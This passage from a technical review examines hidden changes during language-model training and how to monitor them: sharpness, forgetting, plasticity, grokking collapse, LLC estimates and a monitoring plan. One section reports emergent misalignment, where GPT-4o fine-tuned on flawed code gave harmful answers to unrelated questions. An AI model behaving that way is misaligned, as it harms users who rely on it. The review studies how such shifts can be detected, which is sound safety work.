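For *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss after noise by 3, while learning a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Learning the weak feature therefore helps only if no noise is added to the weights afterwards.

Liu and colleagues found that longer training helped with new tasks, but Springer and colleagues found that it hurt. Springer and colleagues argue that the results don't conflict, because training on web text rarely converges. The tests also differ, since fine-tuning changes the model's weights and training a linear classifier on a frozen model's activity does not.

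### Does sharpness cause the forgetting?

Fine-tuned models often *forget*, meaning that they get worse at what they learned in pretraining. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ and the pretraining loss has Hessian *H*, the pretraining loss rises by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta,$$

which is half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. A model in a sharper region should therefore forget more for the same amount of movement.

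The learning rate limits how sharp the region can be. In a direction with curvature *h*, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h*. The distance shrinks only if *h* is below 2/η. A rate of 0.01 allows a curvature of up to 200, and a rate of 0.001 allows 2,000. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, because this reduces the loss, but it also lets the weights settle in places that were too steep before. (The exact limit doesn't carry over to language models, whose optimisers work differently.)

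Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied five language models with public checkpoints. They estimated sharpness from how much adding noise to a model's weights changed its predictions. Two of the models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat during that time and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also rose sharply at the same point.

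This suggests that lowering the learning rate does more harm than training on more tokens. Springer and colleagues' results on small models don't separate the two effects. All the runs ended with a learning rate of zero, but the longer ones also spent more steps at low rates.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on this point is a correlation. A slightly earlier study, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026), deliberately varied the learning rate schedule for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the models trained at a constant rate consistently beat those whose rate had fallen, even where they had looked worse after pretraining. The constant-rate models were also in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

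#### Making the model flatter on purpose

A more direct test is to change the sharpness itself. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using an existing method, *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Training therefore favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly. The paper shares several authors with Springer and colleagues' study.

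Among small models trained to the same pretraining loss, those trained with SAM forgot less than those trained with ordinary AdamW. In models with 60 million weights and equal amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 after SAM and by 0.5 after AdamW. This comparison was at an equal loss on the code, so the SAM models didn't forget less because they had learned less from the code.

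Raising the learning rate or shortening the period in which it falls also reduced forgetting, but sometimes increased the pretraining loss. Of the periods tested, 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, while the shortest, 5%, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning.

The largest test used OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers trained two copies on another 50 billion tokens each, one with SAM and one with the usual recipe. They scored nearly the same on standard tests, 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without it. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies.

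| Later change | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% |

The exception was fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset, for which the paper's conclusion reports no improvement. An earlier passage, however, claims gains on all four datasets.

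The researchers changed how they trained the model, kept the loss or the benchmark score almost equal, and got a different result after fine-tuning. This is the best evidence so far that a property that doesn't show up in the loss can affect what a model does later. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, but it may also change things other than sharpness, such as which features the model learns. The curvature formula is also least accurate for the models that forget most, which are AdamW models with long pretraining, and it overestimates the damage to them. Sharpness probably explains part of the forgetting, but the experiments don't show how much.

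#### Equal fine-tuning loss, unequal forgetting

The same problem can arise during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at a range of learning rates and compared the resulting versions at the same training loss. Versions trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their hidden activity had rotated further from that of the pretrained model.

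A model fine-tuned with larger steps will have rotated further by the time it reaches a given loss. This is because, early in fine-tuning, the rotation from each step grew in proportion to step length, but the fall in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a step of length 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375 and a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5. Doubling the step then doubles the rotation, but the fall in loss grows by only a third.

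Using later, sharper checkpoints had much the same effect as using a higher learning rate. The researchers compared only training losses, so these results don't show which learning rate best balances forgetting against performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

### Networks that stop learning new things

*Loss of plasticity* means that a network becomes worse at learning a new task. This is almost the opposite of the problem with an overtrained model that forgets, which is too easy to change. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and from *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error and its data change as it improves. Watts and colleagues note that a network can lose plasticity even while its training loss is improving.

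Inactive units are one possible reason a network has trouble learning a later task. A ReLU unit whose input is negative on every example outputs zero, and its incoming weights get no gradient. When the task changes, the unit can't contribute unless a new input activates it. A network with half its units inactive could have the same loss as one with none inactive, but it would have far fewer active units to use in learning the new task.

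According to Springer and colleagues' summary of this literature, other researchers have attributed a network's reduced ability to learn to the curvature of the loss, the growth of the weights, or hidden activity that varies in too few directions. Each explanation may be right for different networks, so it is risky to treat any single measurement as a test of whether a network can still learn.

Daniel Murfet suggests that parts of a network resist change once their local learning coefficient (LLC) has fallen, which would also be a loss of plasticity. He compares the fall to pruning in the developing brain. This prediction is still untested, and the list-sorting networks gave mixed evidence for it.

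Rofin and colleagues found that later checkpoints changed more under fine-tuning. This is compatible with Murfet's claim, because they measured the sharpness of whole models, while he was talking about the LLC of individual parts, which can fall while sharpness rises. To test his claim fairly, researchers would need to estimate the LLC of each part throughout pretraining, fine-tune the model on something new, and check whether the parts whose LLC fell most changed least. They would also have to rule out that those parts stayed the same simply because the new task didn't need them.

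### A strategy that appears and then fades

In some tasks, a model can reach the right answer in two ways. Suppose each prompt contains several labeled images, followed by one that the model must label. The model can find a matching image in the prompt and use its label, which is *in-context learning*, or it can use the label it learned in training. If the labels never change, both strategies give the same answer, so the training loss and the accuracy on such prompts may not show which one the model is using.

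In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data of this kind. The models first learned to use the prompt, then gradually lost this ability and relied on memory, while the training loss kept falling. Someone who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore get a model that cannot learn a new label from its prompt.

A tester can detect the difference only by using prompts for which the two strategies produce different answers, for example prompts with changed labels. The hidden change directly affects later behaviour, because a model that has stopped using its prompt will fail when the correct answer is available only there. It is less clear why in-context learning fades. The researchers offered early evidence that circuits for the two strategies compete, and found that penalising large weights may help in-context learning last.

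This loss wasn't flat, and the result comes from data designed to make both strategies work. It doesn't show that large language models lose in-context learning during ordinary pretraining.

### Accuracy that collapses after grokking

A network that has grokked can later stop generalizing well. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports a network without weight decay whose test accuracy rose, as usual in grokking, and then dropped substantially much later. The paper calls this *anti-grokking*. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the same pattern in a second model, trained on modular arithmetic.

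Both papers look for signs of the collapse in the weights, using a measure from the theory that Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, set out. From a layer's weights, one can calculate a list of *eigenvalues*, which show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. In trained networks, most eigenvalues are small and a few are very large. The theory describes how quickly the large ones thin out:

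$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues of size λ. If α is 4, the density falls by a factor of 10,000 when λ grows tenfold. If α is 2, it falls by a factor of only 100, so very large eigenvalues are more common. Martin and Hinrichs claim that learning is best at about α = 2 and that a layer below this value is overfitting. The measure requires no data, so it would be useful for checking a model whose training data are secret.

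In the collapsed networks, one or more layers had an α below 2. Some also had *correlation traps*, which are unusually large eigenvalues that remain after randomly shuffling the layer's weights. Shuffling destroys any learned pattern, so these eigenvalues must come from something else, such as a few very large weights. Two rival measures also changed around the time of the collapse, but neither predicted it unambiguously.

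#### Was there a warning?

*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* calls α an "early indication" of the collapse. A fall in α would be a warning if it came while test accuracy was still near its peak. If α and accuracy began to fall together, the change in α would help to explain the failure, but someone with held-out data would already have noticed it. The paper's summary describes changes in α *during* the collapse, which supports the second reading more than the first.

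A warning sign must also be absent in networks that don't collapse, and two models are far too few to test this. Researchers could fix the threshold of 2 in advance, train many networks with and without weight decay, and count how often α crosses the threshold before a collapse and how often it crosses without one.

The cause is also uncertain. The earlier paper says that the layers overfit "in some yet undetermined way". *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* attributes the drop in accuracy to the correlation traps. Collapsed networks do contain these traps, which is consistent with that explanation, but whatever lowers accuracy could also produce the traps. Removing the traps from a collapsed network would be a better test. The evidence that they cause the drop would be stronger if accuracy recovered and removing other eigenvalues of similar size didn't help.

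### Changes with no known effect

Many of the internal changes in language models have no known consequence. Studies found attention heads exchanging roles, and neurons in the code model changing while its loss stayed flat, but they didn't fine-tune early and late checkpoints to see whether the checkpoints responded differently. These changes may well be harmless, but no experiment has compared their later effects.

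For one kind of change, we can prove that it is harmless. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network, the hidden activity slowly rotates while the output stays the same. If *R* is the rotation, the layers change from *U* and *W* to *RU* and *WR*ᵀ. Suppose we now train the original and the rotated network on the same new task. For an input *x* and an output error *e*, the gradients are

$$\nabla_U = W^{\top} e\,x^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; R\,W^{\top} e\,x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_W = e\,(Ux)^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; e\,(Ux)^{\top} R^{\top}.$$

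Each layer's gradient rotates in the same way as the layer, so the second network is still a rotated copy of the first after every step of gradient descent. Their outputs therefore remain identical throughout the new training, however far the hidden activity had drifted beforehand.

Two things can break this equality. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, so it can update the rotated network differently. A probe fitted to the old hidden activity will give wrong readings after the rotation, even though the network works exactly as before.

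## What should be tracked besides loss and accuracy, and how far can it be trusted?

Some hidden changes alter how a model responds to further training, while others, such as the drift in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network, do not. Telling them apart before training ends requires measurements that can be taken during training. Some of the most informative measurements can't be taken then. For example, Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss requires the finished circuit.

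### What each method needs

| Method | What people must know first | Cost | Largest model in these studies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress measures | The finished circuit | Very low | One-layer transformers | Every other circuit |
| Probes and refitted output layers | What to look for, with labelled examples | Low | 730 million weights | Whether the network uses the information |
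| Loss on each token | Nothing | Almost none | 12 billion | Changes that leave the outputs alone |
| Loss split by token and direction (POLCA) | Nothing | High (curvature, and a gradient for each token) | 40 million | Directions outside the chosen set |
| Repeated circuit analysis | A behaviour and prompts that test it | High | 7 billion | Other behaviours, backup components |
| Activation spectra | Suitable prompts | Low | 7 billion | What the change means |
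| Weight spectra | Nothing, not even the data | Low | Small networks, for late collapse | Which behaviour will suffer |
| Hessian and other sharpness measures | Nothing | Moderate | 8 billion | Most changes in the flat directions |
| Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Nothing, but the sampler needs tuning | High | 9 billion | Small changes, and what changed |

Progress measures and probes are fairly easy to interpret, but they can detect only what people thought to look for. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the LLC can reveal a change without any prior account of the mechanism, but that someone must then work out what changed. They also expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out as separate stages in the LLC curve.

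Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of compute. For each checkpoint of their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 random walks of 200 steps, and each step takes about as much compute as a training step. At 4,000 steps per checkpoint, 100 checkpoints would take 400,000 steps, eight times as many as the training run. Their full LLC curve took about 200 hours on one GPU, even though the model had only 3 million weights. With fewer walks, they later needed about 2 hours per run on a TPU, another kind of AI chip.

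Researchers have tried the LLC on large models despite the computation it requires. Ji and colleagues cite its use on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and on a 9-billion-weight reward model (a model that scores other models' answers). But nobody had an independently identified circuit in those models to check the estimates against.

Activation spectra are much cheaper. Xu fed each model 2,000 sequences of random tokens and measured how many directions each head's output occupied. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction *i*, the *participation ratio* is

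$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The ratio is 1 if the output always lies along one direction and 4 if the output is spread evenly over four. For every induction head that Xu sampled from the final models, the ratio was elevated at or before the first checkpoint at which the head passed the attention test. An elevated ratio might work as an early warning, but "at or before" includes heads whose ratio was first elevated at that same checkpoint, which gives no warning. It would also help to know how many heads have a high ratio but never become induction heads.

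### False alarms

#### Rescaled units

Rescaling a ReLU unit can distort measurements of hidden activity, including Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's Fourier fraction (the share of the activity that depends only on the sum of the two numbers). Suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU units whose responses each have a variance of 1. One responds only to the sum, and the other's average response doesn't depend on the sum, so the fraction is 1/2.

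Doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes, but it raises that unit's variance to 4, so the fraction becomes 4/5. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that the fraction gives more weight to more active units, so it can change even if the features contain the same information.

A simple control is to take one checkpoint, randomly rescale and reorder its units without changing the network's function, and see how much the measurement changes. If it changes as much as it did during training, the change during training is weak evidence about what the network computes.

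#### Sampler settings

An LLC estimate depends on how strongly the random walk pulls the weights back to the checkpoint. For an exactly quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues give a formula that shows how. In the notation used earlier, with μᵢ for the curvature in direction *i*, it is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

Every direction with positive curvature should contribute 1/2 to the LLC, but the pull γ reduces the estimated contribution, especially where the curvature is low. Hoogland and colleagues used *n*β = 21.7 and γ = 100 for their two-layer language model. With these settings, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.09 and one of curvature 10 contributes 0.34. If training only made a valley steeper, the estimated LLC would therefore rise, although the true LLC would stay the same.

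Weakening the pull only partly helps, because the walk can then move to a region of lower loss and produce a negative estimate. Ji and colleagues found that the standard pull was too weak to preserve pythia-1b's predictions, but a pull strong enough to do so produced estimates that reflected the pull and not the data.

Settings that work at the end of training can also fail earlier, when the network is further from a minimum, so Hoogland and colleagues also checked theirs on some earlier checkpoints. Their estimates were stable throughout training if the pull was strong enough, but they call it an open problem why the method works so far from a minimum.

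They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother. That smoothness isn't evidence of precision, so anyone who does this should repeat some estimates with fresh noise. A rise or fall is more believable if it also appears across several values of γ and *n*β and in several training runs.

#### Time axes and missing checkpoints

Hoogland and colleagues drew a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve was flat, or nearly flat, against the logarithm of the training step *t*. The slope on that axis is

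$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt}.$$

A point where the LLC is exactly flat is flat whether training steps are plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis, but a nearly flat point may count as flat on only one of them. On a logarithmic axis, the LLC has to be changing a hundred times more slowly per step at step 100,000 than at step 1,000 to look equally flat. The researchers warn that the stage boundaries also depend on the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance for "nearly flat". In three of their five language-model runs, the last stage split into further stages.

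A logarithmic axis can also make a slow change look abrupt. A change that lasts from step 60,000 to step 100,000 takes up 40% of a 100,000-step run but only about 4% of the width of a logarithmic plot that starts at step 1.

Sparse checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that the share of heads acting as attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, and called this a sharp phase transition. But those checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been gradual. Telling which it was would require checkpoints from in between.

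People can find a flat stretch in almost any curve if they choose the window after seeing the curve, so they should choose the window in advance, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did. It also helps to measure flatness from the raw loss at every update, because averaging can hide large swings.

#### Components that compensate

In the bracket task, removing heads one at a time hid much of their joint effect, so researchers should also remove suspected heads together. The result also depends on whether they replace the missing output with zero, an average, or the output from another prompt. Researchers can check the result by trying more than one replacement and comparing the damage with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

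The score also depends on which tokens the model can choose from. The final pythia-1b gets 59.5% on the bracket task when it can choose any token. But an opening bracket would also be legal at most of the scored positions, and choosing one accounts for 77% of the model's errors. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time. A change in the first score might therefore have little to do with matching brackets.

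### Monitoring a language model by its routing paths

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) proposed an internal measure that could replace some benchmark tests during pretraining. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has a *router* that sends every token to a few of the layer's experts (separate blocks of neurons). A text's *pathway* is the list of its main experts in each layer, in order of importance.

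The *pathway distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text's layer-by-layer list of experts into the other's. For example, if one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, and another uses 3 and 5, then 9 and 1, the distance is 1, because deleting expert 1 from the first text's first layer makes the lists match. Li and colleagues also measured how smoothly each text's routing changes from layer to layer, which they call *pathway consistency*.

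Early in pretraining, the distance was low because most texts took nearly the same path. It rose as the model learned individual texts. After the loss on those texts had levelled off, the distance fell again in every layer except the last, where it rose. A low distance can therefore mean either that a model has hardly begun to learn or that it has learned a great deal.

To test the measures as monitors, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, ran benchmarks on it, and calculated how the scores correlated with each measure.

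| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Scientific text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A loss that tracked accuracy well would have a correlation near −1, so the pathway measures look far better than either loss. (The printed formula for consistency gives *lower* values for smoother routing, which doesn't match the positive correlations, so the sign must have changed somewhere.)

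#### How strong is this evidence?

The correlations are based on few checkpoints. Li and colleagues sampled ten and used only those from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Judging by their rank correlations, this left four to six per subject. For mathematics, the rank correlation is 0.9487, the value four checkpoints give if they are in the expected order apart from one tie. With four independent points, two unrelated quantities have a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. Quantities that both change steadily over training do so much more often.

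For the same reason, the number of training steps is a harder baseline to beat than loss. Once accuracy has started to rise steadily, the step count would also correlate strongly with it, and the step count is known without any extra measurement. To be useful, the pathway measures would have to track accuracy better than the step count does, for instance by following a temporary drop.

The method also can't be applied during training, because it counts a text as learned only if its loss stays close to its value at the *final* checkpoint. Li and colleagues also show test accuracy jumping long after the loss on related training texts had levelled off. But they grouped the test questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly, so the grouping itself partly produces a jump around that time.

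Finally, the correlations are between pathways and accuracy at the same checkpoint, so they don't show that pathways can predict later accuracy. A better test would be to choose the texts based on their losses early in training, then use their pathways to predict accuracy at the next checkpoint, in a training run that wasn't used to develop the method.

### Is loss already good enough?

A sceptic could argue that loss already predicts performance well, and that extra measurements mostly give people more curves to over-interpret. The best recent evidence for this view is a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their sizes, architectures, training settings and tokenizers differ. The method in *Small-Scale Experiments*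 relies on this result, but the paper does not retest it.

What they do test is how predictable the loss is. They fitted a standard formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights,

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}},$$

where *p* is the number of weights, *d* is the amount of data and the Greek letters are constants. They then used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million weights. The formula worked well if they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size and kept the best. With 4 or 16 combinations, there was no clear pattern to fit.

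Small models turned out to be much more sensitive to their training settings than larger ones, which is also a reason to be cautious about hidden changes in small networks. An odd plateau or an internal reorganisation may come from one poorly chosen setting, and most studies of such changes have tried far fewer than 256 settings.

#### Evidence that loss leaves something out

The result about equal loss holds only for models trained on the same data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different pretraining data can lead to different performance for the same amount of computation. Mircea and colleagues also found evidence against the result within one family of models, where late checkpoints of OLMo-1B usually outperformed early checkpoints of OLMo-7B with the same loss.

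Attempts to predict performance on a particular task from loss have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the first 20% of its training run. They compared it with a standard S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy. Although the curve had the advantage of using the true average loss at the later checkpoint, its predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for the network.

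They also tested versions of the network that used less information. The errors below are averages over the ten benchmarks they report separately.

| Information used | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True future average loss, with the S-shaped curve | 3.6 |
| Past accuracy and average token probability | 2.8 |
| Past accuracy only | 2.1 |
| Past accuracy and the probability of every token | 1.8 |

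Most of the improvement comes from past accuracy, which doesn't involve loss. Individual token probabilities help a little more, which supports the idea that averaging discards useful information. Collecting them takes almost no extra work, since people already compute them and only have to skip the averaging.

The S-shaped curve was least accurate on models that differed most from the ones used to fit it. On Pythia and on a model with a different architecture, its error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The training data had also changed, so this doesn't contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues. But it means that someone who trains on a new mixture of data can't assume an older model's relationship between loss and accuracy will still hold.

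An average error of a few points may be acceptable when choosing between two training recipes. Even for that task, Hu and colleagues' network ranked pairs of models correctly 77% of the time, and the S-shaped curve only about 64%. But an average error of this size could easily hide a small change in behaviour that matters for safety.

### The safety argument for looking inside

Researchers in *developmental interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training, worry that a model could acquire a dangerous behaviour without any visible change in its loss. This is possible because a large change on rare tokens barely affects the average. If the loss on one token in a million rises from 1 to 10, the average rises by only 0.000009. The result about equal loss and equal capabilities doesn't rule this out, since a standard benchmark may never test the behaviour.

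The best argument against tracking a network's internals is that people should test its behaviour more widely instead. *Emergent misalignment* supports this argument. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. A loss computed only on the code can't measure those answers, whether it is falling or flat. But ordinary questions revealed the problem without any analysis of the model's weights.

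The case would support internal monitoring if a measurement of the weights or hidden activity showed a warning sign several checkpoints before the harmful answers appeared. Researchers would need to record the fine-tuning loss, the answers and the internal measurement at the same checkpoints. They would also need a comparison run on code without security flaws, to check that the warning sign doesn't appear whenever a model learns to write code.

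Internal measurements have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which behaviour to test. The closest thing to an example is the small regression model that got worse on large inputs as its LLC fell, but the fall didn't show which inputs to test.

False alarms also waste time, especially if people pause a training run to investigate. An alarm triggered by every change of the kind seen in Wilam's code model, where neurons turn over constantly, would be useless. It makes more sense to respond to an internal change by running more behavioural tests, and to stop training only if those tests find a problem.

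### A monitoring plan for one training run

Suppose a team is about to train a language model like pythia-1b, with 1 billion weights, for 143,000 steps on 300 billion tokens. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

Before the main run, the team trains three models of about 70 million weights on the same data with different random seeds. It takes every planned measurement on all three and records how much the results differ between seeds. In the main run, only a change larger than this difference can trigger an alarm. The team also writes down its definition of a plateau, for example a fall of less than 1% in held-out loss over 10,000 steps.

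| When | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Every step | Raw training loss and learning rate |
| Every 1,000 steps | A checkpoint, the probabilities of 256,000 fixed held-out tokens, and margins on the behavioural tests |
| Every 10,000 steps | The main heads for three chosen behaviours, the loss after adding noise to the weights, and forgetting after a short fine-tuning run |

The behavioural tests should include unusual inputs. These could be sentences with a misleading noun before the verb, to test subject-verb agreement, or prompts whose labels differ from those in the training data, to test in-context learning. The team should also ask the model the same set of questions about harmful behaviour at every checkpoint of any later fine-tuning, whatever the fine-tuning data are about.

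Most of these measurements take little compute or storage. To get the token probabilities, the model has to read about 37 million tokens over the whole run, roughly 0.01% of the training data. The 143 checkpoints take up about 286 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. The LLC takes much more compute. At 4,000 steps per estimate, measuring it every 10,000 steps would add about 56,000 steps, or 39% of the run, if each step used a full training batch. The team therefore measures it only on the small models.

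Even a good threshold will produce false alarms. Taking 20 measurements at each of 143 checkpoints gives 2,860 readings, and if each has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by accident, about 29 false alarms are expected. Repeating each suspicious measurement with new prompts would reduce this to about 0.3 if the two results were independent. They won't be fully independent because both come from the same checkpoint, but repeating will still remove many false alarms.

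Now suppose the run develops as pythia-1b did. At step 10,000, L15H7 is the most important head for subject-verb agreement, and by step 20,000 L13H7 has overtaken it. Accuracy has hardly changed. The team responds as follows:

1. It repeats the measurement on new sentences, using two kinds of replacement for the heads' output.
2. It examines the saved checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 20,000 to see whether the handover was gradual.
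3. It removes both heads together and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.
4. It tests the checkpoints from before and after the handover on misleading nouns, adverbs and other unusual sentences.
5. It fine-tunes both checkpoints on the same data with the same settings, then compares what they learn and forget.

If the two checkpoints behave alike, the team records the change and continues training. If the later one makes more mistakes with misleading nouns, the team adds more such sentences to its regular tests and watches whether the problem grows. The team pauses the run only if a behavioural test crosses a limit they set before training began.

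The two checkpoints also differ by 10,000 steps of ordinary learning, so a difference in their behavior doesn't prove that the new head caused it. The team can train a second copy from step 10,000 to step 20,000 with the data in a different order, which adds 7% to the run's compute. If errors increase in both copies but the heads change in only one, the change in heads probably didn't cause the increase.
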